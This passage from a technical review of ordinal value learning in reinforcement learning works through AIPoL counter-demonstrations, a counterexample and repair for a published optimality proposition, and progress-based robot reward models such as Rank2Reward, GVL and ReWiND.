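| Pseudo-value | 0 | 4 | 10 | 4 | 5 |

If the gamble reaches the best state with probability $p$, it is the better choice under $V^*$ when $p$ is above 0.6 and under the pseudo-values when $p$ is above 0.4. The two disagree only when $p$ is between 0.4 and 0.6. A pseudo-value function gets every possible gamble right only if it places the middle state 60 per cent of the way from worst to best, as $V^*$ does. Every other state's relative position must also match, so $\hat U$ must equal $aV^* + b$ for some positive $a$. A ranking algorithm has no information about these positions. The gaps between its pseudo-values come from the margin, the regularisation and the way the designer describes the states.

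Some gambles can be compared using only the order of states. For example, an even chance of 6 or 10 is at least as good as a sure 6 under any change to the values that preserves their order. More generally, the order is enough when, for every level, one action is at least as likely as the other to reach or exceed it. This condition is called first-order stochastic dominance. Weng (2011) points out in *Markov Decision Processes with Ordinal Rewards* that it leaves many comparisons undecided.

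Weng studied robots that know only the order of their rewards, which is weaker information than the order of values. In his example, action $a$ keeps the robot in state 1 for a small reward. Action $b$ gives a big reward but has an even chance of moving the robot to state 2, where it gets nothing and then returns to state 1. The discount factor is 0.5. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0, action $b$ is better, with a value of 3.2 against 2. With rewards of 10, 9 and 0, action $a$ is better, with 18 against 16. The order would also reverse if $b$ always led to state 2, because $b$ would be worth 2.67 against 2 with the first rewards and 13.3 against 18 with the second. The sizes of rewards matter because a return adds them up over time, whereas a value already includes that sum. Weng also proves that the size of the reward doesn't matter when only one reward is non-zero, as in the corridor.

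An agent can choose between actions with uncertain outcomes from order alone, but only by changing what counts as the best action. Joppen and Fürnkranz (2019), in *Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search*, score a game move by how often its outcome beats those of the other moves. In their example, one move gives results of 0.1, 1 and 0.1, while another gives 0.3, 0.35 and 0.25. The first has the higher average, but the second wins two thirds of the comparisons, so their rule picks the second. Weng, in *Ordinal Decision Models for Markov Decision Processes*, proposes a rule based on quantiles, such as the median outcome. Changing the outcomes' values without changing their order doesn't affect which action either rule picks, but neither rule generally maximises expected return.

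*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) describes the same difficulty with language models. A model's overall quality depends on its answers to many prompts, and a record of which answers people preferred doesn't show which prompts matter most. In one example, a model wins two comparisons out of three with answers that are better by 0.2 each, while the other model wins the third by avoiding a medical error worth 100. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm using only such comparisons can always find the best available model. To address this, they asked five people how much they would pay for the better answer in each of more than 25,000 pairs. Training on these amounts cut the squared error in predicting new ones by 56 per cent compared with training on choices alone. This is evidence that the amounts contain consistent information, but it doesn't show that they measure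 importance correctly.

Approximately correct state values limit the loss from acting greedily, even when actions have random outcomes. If a value function is within $\varepsilon$ of $V^*$ in every state, its greedy policy loses at most $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is 1.8 when $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) proves a version of this result that also covers risk-averse robots. There is no comparable bound for a value function that orders the states correctly but gets the differences between their values wrong.

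### Proposition 2 and its five assumptions

Sebag and colleagues nevertheless tried to show that order can be enough under chance if the chance is mild. The greedy policy now picks the action with the highest expected pseudo-value, $\mathbb{E}\,\hat U(s'_{s,a})$. Proposition 2 makes five assumptions:

1. **$V^*$ is continuous.** It has no sudden jumps between neighbouring states.
2. **$\hat U$ has the same order as $V^*$** over the whole state space.
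3. **The transition noise is $\beta$-sub-Gaussian.** The probability that the next state lies more than a distance $t$ from its mean is below $2e^{-\beta t^2}$ for every $t$. A large $\beta$ means that the robot rarely ends up far from where it was expected to go.
4. **$\hat U$ is Lipschitz with constant $L$.** The pseudo-values of two states differ by less than $L$ times the distance between them, so $\hat U$ is nowhere steeper than $L$.
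5. **The chosen action has a margin of $M$.** In every state, its expected pseudo-value is more than $M$ above that of any other action.

According to the proposition, the greedy policy is optimal if $2L < M\beta$. (Sebag and colleagues write that the Lipschitz constant is $M$, but the claim makes sense only if it is $L$.) The idea is that when there is little noise and $\hat U$ slopes gently, averaging over next states should hardly change the scores, so an action with clearly the highest score should be the best one.

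### A counterexample

The following check is this report's own. Whether a policy is optimal can't depend on the unit of length, but the condition $2L < M\beta$ does, because its two sides have different units. If we measure states in metres, $L$ is in value per metre and $M\beta$ is in value per square metre. With $L = 1.01$, $M = 0.99$ and $\beta = 2.2$, the condition holds, since 2.02 is less than 2.178. In centimetres, the same robot has $L = 0.0101$ and $\beta = 0.00022$, so $2L$ is 0.0202, $M\beta$ is about 0.00022, and the condition fails.

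The more serious problem is that nothing limits how steeply $V^*$ can rise. Let the state be a position $x$ between 0 and 2, and let $\hat U(x) = x$. Let $V^*(x)$ equal $x$ up to position 1 and then rise linearly to 20,000 at position 2. From every position, a safe action leads to position 1. A risky action leads to position 2 with probability 1 in 10,000 and otherwise to position 0.

| | Position 0 | Position 1 | Position 2 | Safe action | Risky action |
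|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $V^*$ | 0 | 1 | 20,000 | 1 | 2 |
| Pseudo-value | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.0002 |

The risky action is better, but the greedy policy based on $\hat U$ always chooses the safe one. $V^*$ is the optimal value function when $\gamma = 0.9$ and $r(x) = V^*(x) - 1.8$. The best action always has an expected next value of 2, or 1.8 after discounting, so the Bellman equation holds at every position.

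All five assumptions hold as well. Both functions are continuous and increase with $x$, so they have the same order. The slope of $\hat U$ is 1, which is below 1.01, and the safe action beats the risky one by 0.9998, which is above 0.99. The safe action has no noise, and the risky action's mean next position is 0.0002. For the noise assumption, the critical case is the risky action's jump to position 2, which is 1.9998 from the mean. This jump has probability 0.0001, and the assumption allows about 0.0003 for jumps that far. Since $2L < M\beta$ also holds, Proposition 2 implies that always playing safe is optimal. But that policy is worth 9 less than the best one from every position. Raising the 20,000 would make the loss as large as we like without violating any assumption.

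The published proof replaces each action with a single state whose $V^*$ equals the action's expected $V^*$. Continuity guarantees that such a state exists, but the proof wrongly assumes that it is close to the mean next state. For the risky action, this state is at about 1.00005, a whole unit away from the mean. The mismatch in units comes from a separate error, in which an integral uses the probability of exceeding a distance instead of a probability density.

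### An assumption that repairs the result

The missing ingredient is a limit on the steepness of $V^*$, weighed against how much better the best action is. Let $K$ be the Lipschitz constant of $V^*$, and let $\delta$ be an upper limit on the average distance between the next state and its mean, $\bar s_a$, for any action $a$. The noise assumption guarantees that $\sqrt{\pi/\beta}$ is such a limit. Assume also that each mean is itself a possible state. The greedy policy is then optimal if two conditions replace $2L < M\beta$:

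- The margin $M$ is at least $2L\delta$.
- In every state, the expected $V^*$ of the best action exceeds that of any other action by at least $2K\delta$.

To see why, let $a$ be the greedy choice and $b$ any other action. For each action, the expected pseudo-value differs from the pseudo-value of the mean next state by at most $L\delta$. A margin of $2L\delta$ therefore ensures that $\hat U(\bar s_a) > \hat U(\bar s_b)$. Because the orders agree, $V^*(\bar s_a) > V^*(\bar s_b)$. Going back from the means to the expected values costs at most $K\delta$ for each action, so

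$$\mathbb{E}\,V^*(s'_{s,a}) > \mathbb{E}\,V^*(s'_{s,b}) - 2K\delta$$

If $b$ were the best action, its value would exceed that of $a$ by at least $2K\delta$, which contradicts this inequality. Both conditions now compare values with other values, so the choice of scale no longer matters.

In the counterexample, $K$ is 19,999 and the average distance is about 0.0004, so the best action would need a lead of about 16 for the repaired result to give a guarantee. Its lead is only 1, so the result correctly gives none. Real tasks can also have steep values, such as at the top of a staircase, where a few centimetres can determine whether a robot stays safe or falls and breaks.

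The 2014 version by Mayeur and colleagues limited the steepness of $V^*$ to $K$, while the later proposition requires only continuity. They assume that the next state is always within a distance $c$ of its mean, and their robot picks the action whose mean next state has the highest pseudo-value. The robot picks the best action if that action leads by more than $2Kc$ in expected $V^*$. Otherwise, it may pick another action, but one whose expected $V^*$ is at most $2Kc$ lower. The robot never averages pseudo-values, so changing them without changing their order doesn't affect its decisions. But the mean next state can be misleading. If a robot is equally likely to pass a pillar on the left or on the right, its mean next position may be inside the pillar.

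### An order within each run is not an order over all states

Both propositions assume that $\hat U$ orders every pair of states correctly. Designed experiments compare only states from the same run, and in the follower robot's training data those comparisons cover about 9 per cent of all pairs of images.

Suppose one bicycle falls to the left, passing through leans of 0, 2, 5 and 9 degrees, and another falls to the right, passing through 0, 1, 3 and 6 degrees. This example ignores how fast they are falling. A function that scores the upright bicycle 10, the three left leans 9, 8 and 7, and the three right leans 3, 2 and 1 satisfies every comparison within both runs. But it scores a lean of 9 degrees to the left above one of 1 degree to the right. If the designer describes the state only by the size of the lean, a single weight puts all seven leans in the right order, including the left and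 right leans that the experiments never compare with each other.

A robot can act well without knowing the complete order. In the deterministic case, it only has to rank a best next state above the other states it could reach in one step. *Direct Value Learning: Reinforcement Learning and Anti-Imitation*, an abstract of the method, accordingly requires only the same "local order" as a nearly optimal value function. Mayeur and colleagues add that the order matters mainly near good trajectories.

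But even a local order requires comparing the results of several actions in the same state, and a single run may record the result of only one. Chrestien and colleagues train their heuristics on the comparisons a planner has to make, between the next state on a good path and the alternatives it could explore. Their training data include solved problems, which a designer who can only produce failures doesn't have. AIPoL relies on the learned function to generalise from one run to another, and Sebag and colleagues treat the number of runs needed as an experimental question.

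## How well does learning from deliberate failure work, and where does it break?

Sebag and colleagues tested AIPoL on three simulated problems that researchers often use to compare learning algorithms. A weak car has to climb out of a valley, a bicycle has to stay upright, and a pendulum has to swing up and stop at the top. Mayeur and colleagues had already reported results for the car and the bicycle in 2014. AIPoL needed very few recordings:

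| | Mountain car | Bicycle | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-demonstrations | 1 | 20 | 1 |
| Steps in each | 1,000 | 5 | 1,000 |
| Starting state | the goal | random | the goal |
| Controller | neutral | random | neutral |
| Ordered pairs of states | 499,500 | 200 | 499,500 |

All three experiments used a Ranking SVM with a Gaussian kernel. With this kernel, the value function is a weighted sum of bumps, one centred on each recorded state, whereas the follower robot's value function weighted the numbers in the state directly. Each bump is highest at its own state and fades with distance. The kernel width, $\sigma$, sets how quickly the bumps fade and therefore how far the algorithm generalises from each recorded state.

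### A car that rolls down from the goal

The car's engine is too weak to drive straight up the hill, so the car has to rock back and forth to gain momentum. Its state is its position and speed, and it can drive forward, drive backward or stay in neutral.

For the counter-demonstration, the experimenters place the car at the goal on top of the hill and leave it in neutral. It rolls down and swings across the valley, and friction makes each swing lower than the last, so earlier states generally have more energy than later ones. A car with more energy is usually closer to getting out of the valley, so a greedy policy that prefers earlier states tends to choose actions that add energy.

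Sebag and colleagues compared AIPoL with SARSA, a standard algorithm that learns the values of state-action pairs from its own trials. SARSA had 100 trials of up to 1,000 steps each. The researchers varied the friction from 0 to 0.02 and averaged, over 20 runs, the number of steps each learned policy took to reach the goal. AIPoL did clearly better with friction between 0.01 and 0.02, while SARSA did better when friction was low. Above 0.02, the engine couldn't get the car up the hill and both methods failed.

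Sebag and colleagues give the low-friction range as 0 to 0.05, which can't be right because it includes the range in which AIPoL won. The most likely explanation is a missing zero. A range of 0 to 0.005 would fit the other results and leave 0.005 to 0.01 as a transition.

AIPoL outperformed SARSA, but the two methods had different information. AIPoL's only recording began at the goal, so it had an example of the best state from the start, whereas SARSA had to find the goal by trial and error. A closer comparison would start some of SARSA's trials near the top of the hill. The researchers also point out that AIPoL's value function is much smoother than SARSA's. Smoothness is weak evidence of quality here, because AIPoL's function was built from wide Gaussian bumps, which produce smooth functions, while SARSA's was built from a coarse grid of tiles.

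### When rolling away costs nothing

Without friction, the car loses no energy as it rolls. It crosses the valley, climbs the other side and rolls back to the goal, so its later states can be better than its earlier ones.

Suppose this round trip takes eight steps and the engine is too weak to shorten it. As in the corridor, reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. Each state's value then depends on how many steps remain.

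| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps until the goal | 0 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Value | 1 | 0.478 | 0.531 | 0.590 | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

The value falls once, when the car leaves the goal, and then rises at every step. At step 2 the car is at the bottom of the valley moving away from the goal, and at step 6 it is in the same place but moving towards the goal. The ranking method treats step 2 as the better state. Of the 36 pairs in this run, 28 are in the wrong order, seven are in the right order, and one compares the goal with itself.

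Slack can't fix this, because most of the pairs are wrong and the wrong ones all err in the same direction. Adding more runs of the same kind would repeat the error.

The pendulum's counter-demonstration also starts at the goal with no push from the motor, so it should need some friction too. The researchers varied friction only for the car.

A designer could look for this problem before training. *Learning to Undo* (2025) uses a measure called precedence, which is how often one state comes after another when both occur in the same run. It treats a share near 1 as a sign that the change is irreversible and a share near 0.5 as a sign that the states have no consistent order. If the frictionless car went round many times, most pairs of states would have a share near 0.5, which would suggest that time order carries little information about value. A share near 1 would be less informative, since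 a robot that reliably reaches its goal also produces a consistent order.

### A bicycle that falls from anywhere

The bicycle's state consists of the angles of the handlebar and the frame, and how fast each is changing. The rider can turn the handlebar, lean or do nothing. The goal is to stay upright for 30,000 steps. If the rider acts at random, a bicycle that starts in balance falls after about 200 steps.

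Sebag and colleagues started 20 runs in random states, took random actions and stopped each run after five steps. The resulting policy kept the bicycle up for 30,000 steps in all 100 test runs. Learning from a single five-step run that started from balance also gave 100 successes out of 100. A policy with this record is reliable but not necessarily perfect, because one with a true failure rate of 3 per cent would still succeed 100 times in a row about one time in 20.

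This is a surprisingly good result for so little data. The single run contains five states and ten comparisons, and it ends long before the bicycle would normally fall. If the bicycle tips to the left during those five steps, no comparison involves a lean to the right. The rest of the policy's skill must come from how the kernel generalises and from the transition model, which the policy uses to test actions before taking them. The researchers don't separate these contributions.

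Mayeur and colleagues were more cautious about the bicycle than the 2016 work. They listed it as a task where bad behaviour might be hard to generate and suggested extra constraints on the bad runs. A bicycle started in a random state may be about to right itself, in which case the next few states are better, not worse.

Sebag and colleagues compare AIPoL's 20 short runs with two methods that learn from a person's preferences, which they say needed 15 and 20 ranked trajectories. The 15 comes from *Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014), and the 20 from *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012). These numbers measure different things. Each query in the 2012 paper shows two bicycle trajectories of 300 steps, so 20 queries involve 12,000 steps, compared with 100 for AIPoL. Each query also needs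 a judgment, which AIPoL does not. In the paper's experiments, a program that knew a good policy made these judgments.

Both rival methods also had a simulator, so the transition model doesn't explain the gap in this case. The policy that Wilson and colleagues learn chooses an action directly from features of the state and doesn't need the simulator after training, whereas AIPoL's policy has to call its model at every step. Akrour and colleagues also solved a version with continuous actions and a policy with 210 weights, which is a different search problem from choosing among a few fixed actions.

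AIPoL saves human effort on a task like balancing a bicycle, where almost everybody agrees on what failure looks like. If the designer wanted the bicycle to ride in a particular style, falling over would provide no information about that style.

### A pendulum that has to stop at the top

The pendulum's motor is too weak to lift it directly, so the pendulum must swing back and forth to gain speed and then slow down in time to stay up. The state is the pendulum's angle and speed, and there are three actions. AIPoL had the transition model and learned from one fall of 1,000 steps. With good settings, the pendulum reached the top in 3 seconds and stayed there.

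Sebag and colleagues say AIPoL's 3 seconds match the state of the art, a method that needed an average of 10 seconds of interaction. That method, a form of Bayes-adaptive planning, starts out uncertain about how the pendulum responds and learns this while acting, so its 10 seconds include learning the dynamics. AIPoL's 3 seconds cover only the final swing, after the algorithm has received the dynamics and a recording that starts at the goal. The comparison shows that AIPoL can solve the problem, but not that it learns as quickly.

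Success on the pendulum also depends heavily on the kernel width. If the kernels are too narrow, the algorithm doesn't generalise and the pendulum never reaches the top. If they are too wide, the value function is too coarse near the top, so the pendulum brakes too late and falls down the other side. With the slack penalty $C$ set to 1, AIPoL worked when $1/\sigma^2$ was between 1.7 and 2.7 ($\sigma$ between roughly 0.61 and 0.77). It also worked when both $C$ and $1/\sigma^2$ were very small.

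The obvious way to find these settings is to try several and see which keeps the pendulum up, but this requires test runs and a way to recognise success. A designer who can't write a reward function may still be able to recognise success by watching, although this adds to the human effort that AIPoL is meant to reduce.

### Learning which action is better without a model

When there is no transition model, AIPoL learns a second function, $\hat Q(s,a)$, which ranks pairs of a state and an action. The method has five steps:

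1. Learn the pseudo-value function $\hat U$ from the counter-demonstrations.
2. Let the robot act at random and record triplets $(s, a, s')$, each with a state, the action taken and the next state.
3. Compare two triplets, and rank $(s_1,a_1)$ above $(s_2,a_2)$ if $\hat U(s'_1) > \hat U(s'_2)$.
4. Train a Ranking SVM on these comparisons, with a margin of 1 as before.
5. In each state, take the action with the highest $\hat Q$.

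Between steps 3 and 4, two filters remove unhelpful comparisons. The nearness filter keeps a pair only if its starting states are close together. If one car starts near the goal and another at the bottom of the valley, the first will be in a better state one step later whatever the two cars do, so the algorithm learns nothing about actions by comparing them. The maximum distance was 10 per cent of the diameter of the state space for the car and 1 per cent for the bicycle.

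Even neighbouring states can differ in value, so the improvement filter also considers the value of the starting state. Suppose driving forward takes the car from a state worth 5.0 to one worth 5.4, while driving backward takes it from a neighbouring state worth 5.6 to one worth 5.5. Step 3 alone would rank driving backward higher because 5.5 is more than 5.4. But driving forward raised the value by 0.4, while driving backward lowered it by 0.1. The filter keeps a pair only if the higher-ranked action also improved the value more, so it discards this one.

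The published formula for the filter has the opposite sign. It requires

$$\hat U(s_1) - \hat U(s'_1) > \hat U(s_2) - \hat U(s'_2)$$

which means that the higher-ranked action must cause the larger *drop* in value. In the example, this formula would keep the misleading pair. It would also discard every useful comparison between two actions in the same state, because the action with the better result always has the smaller drop. Sebag and colleagues describe the filter in words as requiring a "higher value improvement", and their formula for the bicycle subtracts the starting value from the later one, as it should. The correct condition is therefore

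$$\hat U(s'_1) - \hat U(s_1) > \hat U(s'_2) - \hat U(s_2)$$

Mayeur and colleagues print the same reversed sign for the car and the correct one for the bicycle. In their version, the filter alone determines which action ranks higher, so a program that followed the printed formula would teach the car to prefer the worse action. The car reached the goal, so their program almost certainly used the correct sign.

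With 500 comparisons for the car and 5,000 for the bicycle, the method performed about as well as it did with a model. These totals include only comparisons that passed the filters, so the robot may have to collect more data than they suggest. If recorded states were spread evenly over a square, about one pair in 16 would be within 10 per cent of the square's diameter of each other. In a four-dimensional cube with a limit of 1 per cent, fewer than one pair in a million would be close enough. States from real bicycle runs cluster, which makes close pairs much more common, but finding them still gets harder quickly as the number of dimensions grows.

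The rankings are also biased when neighbouring states have different rewards. An action's true value includes the reward of the state it starts from, but step 3 uses only the next state's value. Suppose one state has a reward of 0 and its best action leads to a state worth 10, while a neighbouring state has a reward of 2 and its best action leads to a state worth 9. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the true values of these actions are 9 and 10.1, but the method ranks the first action higher.

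Sebag and colleagues say that the bias disappears if the reward is 0 almost everywhere, and that the improvement filter reduces it otherwise. The bias would also disappear with a reward of −1 at every step, so the first claim holds more widely than they suggest. But the filter doesn't reduce the bias in this example. The two states are worth 9 and 10.1, so the first action improves the value by 1 and the second lowers it by 1.1, and the corrected filter keeps the pair. The reversed formula would remove the pair, but it would also remove the comparisons the robot needs most.

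The bias has a limited effect because the robot only chooses between actions in the same state, where the reward is the same for all of them. It can still cause errors when the algorithm generalises from neighbouring states. Chance can also cause errors, because a triplet records only one outcome of an action. An action that usually does slightly better but occasionally ends in disaster can therefore win most of its comparisons.

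### States that are easy to enter and hard to leave

Sebag and colleagues consider irreversibility the most important limitation of AIPoL, meaning tasks where getting from one state to another is much quicker than getting back. AIPoL requires that the poor controller move into worse states and that a good controller be able to return through them in roughly the reverse order. Irreversible tasks violate the second condition, whereas the car failed at low friction because its motion was too reversible to meet the first.

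Suppose a robot starts at its goal and wanders away in a straight line for three steps. In a second run, it falls into a pit right next to the goal and stays there. Climbing out and returning takes 20 steps. If the algorithm can choose a separate score for each state and $C$ is at least 2, it learns the scores in the last row.

| | Goal | One step away | Two steps away | Three steps away | Pit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
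| Steps back to the goal | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 20 |
| $V^*$ | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 | 0.122 |
| Learned score | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |

These scores satisfy every useful comparison in both runs. But all the algorithm has learned about the pit is that it is worse than the goal, so regularisation leaves the pit's score at 0. A robot choosing between the pit and the spot three steps away would choose the pit.

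A third run that wandered three steps away and then fell into a pit there would supply the missing comparisons if the algorithm represented both pits in the same way. But the designer would have to know that such a run was needed, and it might be expensive on a real robot.

### Actions whose effect shows late

In the bicycle simulator, an action changes the angles only two steps later. A policy that looked one step ahead would find nearly the same angles whatever it did. Sebag and colleagues therefore let the policy look two steps ahead:

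$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}\,\hat U(s'')$$

Here $a'$ is the second action and $s''$ is the state after both. With three actions, the policy has to check nine sequences. The number of sequences is the number of actions raised to the power of the delay, so a delay of ten steps would require $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ checks for every decision. The researchers suggest committing to one action for several steps instead, which reduces the number to three but gives the robot less precise control.

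In principle, a delay shouldn't require looking more than one step ahead. If an action is going to matter later, it must affect the next state, or that state would lack the Markov property. The bicycle's state includes the speeds at which its angles are changing, which can reflect that effect. A pseudo-value function that ordered states exactly right would depend on these speeds, so one step would be enough for the greedy policy. The need to look further suggests that the function learned from a few short runs captures the angles better than their speeds.

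Without a model, the method compares states two steps apart, and the robot chooses the second action at random. This adds little noise on the bicycle because the second action hasn't yet affected the angles. With longer delays, more random actions would come between an action and its effect, and some of them would have effects of their own.

### Unvisited states and the cost of training

One long fall covers the car's two-dimensional state space well because the car passes through most combinations of position and speed as it loses energy. A state space with more dimensions is harder to cover. If we divide each of the bicycle's four numbers into ten ranges, there are 10,000 combinations, and the 100 recorded states can fall into at most 1 per cent of them. A robot with 24 such numbers would have $10^{24}$ combinations.

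Sebag and colleagues argue that errors in bad regions are almost harmless if the robot spends little time there. This is plausible for a bicycle near balance, but a robot that ends up in a bad region by accident needs accurate values to get out. A poor controller may also never reach some good states. For example, a random controller that starts with a finished tower of blocks will knock it down, but may never pass through the careful arrangements that a builder would use to build it.

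More recordings would help, but training on them takes much more computation. The researchers report that the computation needed to learn $\hat Q$ grows with the square of the number of comparisons, so the bicycle's 5,000 comparisons would need about 100 times as much as the car's 500. The number of possible comparisons grows roughly with the square of the number of triplets, so without filtering, doubling the recordings would require about 16 times as much computation. The researchers propose switching to ranking methods whose computation grows linearly, such as neural networks.

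### Later experiments with related methods

Like AIPoL, *Time Reversal as Self-Supervision* (2018) starts at the goal and moves away from it, but it then trains a model to predict the way back by reversing the recordings. In simulation, it produced realistic routes to the goal for joining two or three blocks and for stacking a tower. On the two-block task, it did about as well as a method that knew the true goal position. These results are encouraging for the docking experiment that Meunier and colleagues proposed, since both rely on taking something apart to learn how to put it together. The method depends on the way back resembling the way out, so irreversible steps remain a problem.

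*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) makes behaviour worse in controlled amounts by training a policy to imitate a mediocre demonstration, then replacing a growing share of its actions with random ones. It ranks whole trajectories by their level of noise. When this ranking was checked against the true reward in simulated robot tasks and Atari games, performance fell as noise increased, down to the level of random play. AIPoL would benefit from a similar check, because its experiments measure the final policy but not how many pairs in the counter-demonstrations are in the right order.

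Failed demonstrations from people can also be useful. In *Ergodic imitation* (2021), 24 participants each gave three positive and three negative demonstrations of balancing a pole on a moving cart. Adding the negative ones consistently improved learning. The experimenters could specify the task from negative demonstrations alone, but considered this "likely impractical for most tasks". Balancing a pole has a small state space and a single obvious way to fail, like the problems on which AIPoL did well.

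## Can ordinary recordings of robots supply the order instead?

A falling bicycle passes through states that get steadily worse, whereas later frames in a recording of a task done well should be better than earlier ones, because each step should bring the robot closer to finishing. In the corridor, a robot that walks from the left-hand end to the goal visits the same six squares as one that starts at the goal and keeps stepping left, but in the opposite order. Both runs give the same 15 comparisons.

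Laboratories already have many recordings of this kind. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) draws on Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of about a million demonstrations from 22 kinds of robot. With this much data, researchers can train a single value function for many tasks, each described by a written instruction. But nearly all of these recordings show success, whereas a robot that is still learning mostly fails.

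### Two ways to turn time into value

The simplest label is the fraction of the recording that has passed. *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) gives frame $t$ of a good recording with $T$ frames the value $t/T$. In the corridor, these labels rise from 1/6 to 1 in equal steps, while $V^*$ rises from 0.590 to 1 in steps that get larger. Both put the states in the same order, which is enough for a greedy robot whose actions have deterministic effects.

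The alternative is to learn only the order. Yang, Tjia and colleagues (2024), in *Rank2Reward*, pick two frames from the same video and train a score $u$ with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for the outcome of comparisons:

$$P(s_i \text{ is better than } s_j) = \frac{e^{u(s_i)}}{e^{u(s_i)} + e^{u(s_j)}}$$

If the scores are 2 and 1, the first frame is better with probability 0.73. Training adjusts $u$ to make this probability high whenever $s_i$ is the later frame. DIVA's ranking method stops pushing two states' scores apart once they differ by 1, but here a wider gap always reduces the error slightly.

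Yang and colleagues assume that the true reward is positive in every state and conclude that $V^*$ rises along the best trajectory. This doesn't follow. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a robot that gets a reward of 2 now and 1 at every later step moves from a state worth 11 to one worth 10. When actions have certain effects, the Bellman equation shows that value rises from one step of an optimal path to the next exactly when

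$$r(s_t) < (1-\gamma)\,V^*(s_{t+1})$$

The condition holds in the corridor, where the only reward comes at the end. Time order is therefore a reasonable guide for tasks that end when the robot reaches a goal, such as putting a cup on a plate.

### Using progress as a reward

These methods do not show what each motor command does, so most of the researchers use the estimated progress as a reward and let the robot find good actions by reinforcement learning.

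This treats a value as if it were a reward, which can go wrong. Suppose the robot receives its current progress as a reward at every step, and the run ends when it finishes. With $\gamma = 0.9$, staying at 0.9 progress forever gives a return of 9. Finishing on the next step gives $0.9 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.8$, so the robot does better by never finishing. *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) adds a bonus for success, which would have to exceed 8 in this example to make finishing the better choice.

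A robot can also exploit errors in the progress estimate. Yang and colleagues point out that a function trained only on good videos may give high scores to states that no video contains. To prevent this, they train a classifier $D(s)$ to estimate the probability that a state comes from the videos and not from the robot's own attempts. With $p(s)$ for the estimated progress, the reward becomes

$$\hat r(s) = p(s)\left(\frac{D(s)}{1-D(s)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

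The constant $\alpha$ sets the classifier's weight. If $\alpha = 1$ and $D(s) = 0.1$, the state keeps only a ninth of its progress score. This holds the robot close to the demonstrated path but also lowers the reward for a better route that nobody has demonstrated.

### Pauses, retries and repaired mistakes

Even good recordings contain moments when the robot makes no progress. Suppose a person steers the corridor robot, starting three steps from the goal, and the robot slips back once, pauses and then walks to the goal.

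| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps to the goal | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Value under the best policy | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Fraction of the recording | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 1 |

Of the 28 pairs of frames, 18 are in the right order, seven show the same square twice, and three are in the wrong order. The three wrong pairs all rank the square after the slip above the better square before it. A model that averages the labels for each square still gets the order right, with values of 0.406 three steps away and 0.5 two steps away. But the spacing between the values is wrong, because the pause raised the average for the square where the robot waited.

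An unnecessary detour has the same effect as the slip. A necessary detour, such as moving a lid out of the way, does increase the value, even if the task looks further from finished in the picture.

A few slips among many smooth recordings should do little harm. A consistent habit is worse, because averaging doesn't remove it. For example, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, found that some operators in their data keep recording after the task is done, so the label $t/T$ is still below 1 when the robot finishes. The researchers inspected ten recordings from each source to find where the task ended.

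### When the model learns the clock

A model can also predict progress in a good video without understanding the task, by raising its estimate with every frame. Ma and colleagues found this problem in vision-language models, which are trained on images and text and can answer questions about pictures. They gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a robot video and asked how much of the task was complete in each frame. When the frames were in order, it tended to give steadily rising percentages regardless of how well the robot had done.

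Generative Value Learning (GVL) shuffles the frames so that the model has to judge each one by its content. The first frame stays in place as a reference, because many videos look just as plausible backwards. The researchers measure success by value-order correlation, a rank correlation between the estimated values and the true order of the frames. It is 1 when the two orders match perfectly and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

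They tested 20 recordings from each of 50 public datasets, without training the model on any robot data. Most correlations were high, and GVL clearly did better than LIV, an earlier value model trained on videos of people. It was less accurate in a later test by Liang and colleagues, who ran it with GPT-5 mini on recordings from new laboratories. The average correlation was 0.21, against 0.94 for their own model, Robometer. (They used a linear correlation with time instead of a rank correlation.)

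Ma and colleagues also use the correlation to find poor recordings, since a robot that retries a step returns to similar-looking states and the correct values no longer rise steadily. But a low correlation can also result from the model assigning the wrong values to a good recording. A high correlation on a successful video doesn't show that the model would detect a failure.

Zhang and colleagues use a different method to keep their network, ReWiND, from relying on elapsed time. They mark the position of the first frame only, because the network could work out the answer from the markers if every frame had one. Liang and colleagues cut every clip to eight frames so that a clip's length doesn't indicate its quality.

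### Making failures out of successes

ReWiND takes its name from its method of creating failures. During training, it plays a successful video up to a random frame and then runs it backwards for a while. If the robot has just grasped a cup, the reversed part looks as though it is dropping the cup. For a ten-frame video that turns back at frame 6 and rewinds three frames, the progress labels are

$$0.1,\; 0.2,\; 0.3,\; 0.4,\; 0.5,\; 0.6,\; 0.5,\; 0.4,\; 0.3$$

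The model therefore has examples in which progress falls. Zhang and colleagues also pair videos with the wrong instruction and label every frame 0.

ReWiND trained a reward model on five demonstrations of each of 20 simulated tasks in Meta-World, a standard set of robot-arm problems, and on about 356,000 recordings from Open X-Embodiment. It then tested whether the model's rewards put failed runs, near-successes and successes in the right order on 17 new tasks, using two runs of each kind per task.

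| Version | Correlation with time in new successful videos | Correlation with the true order of failed, near-successful and successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Full ReWiND | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Without rewinding | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| With a position marker on every frame | 0.85 | 0.71 |
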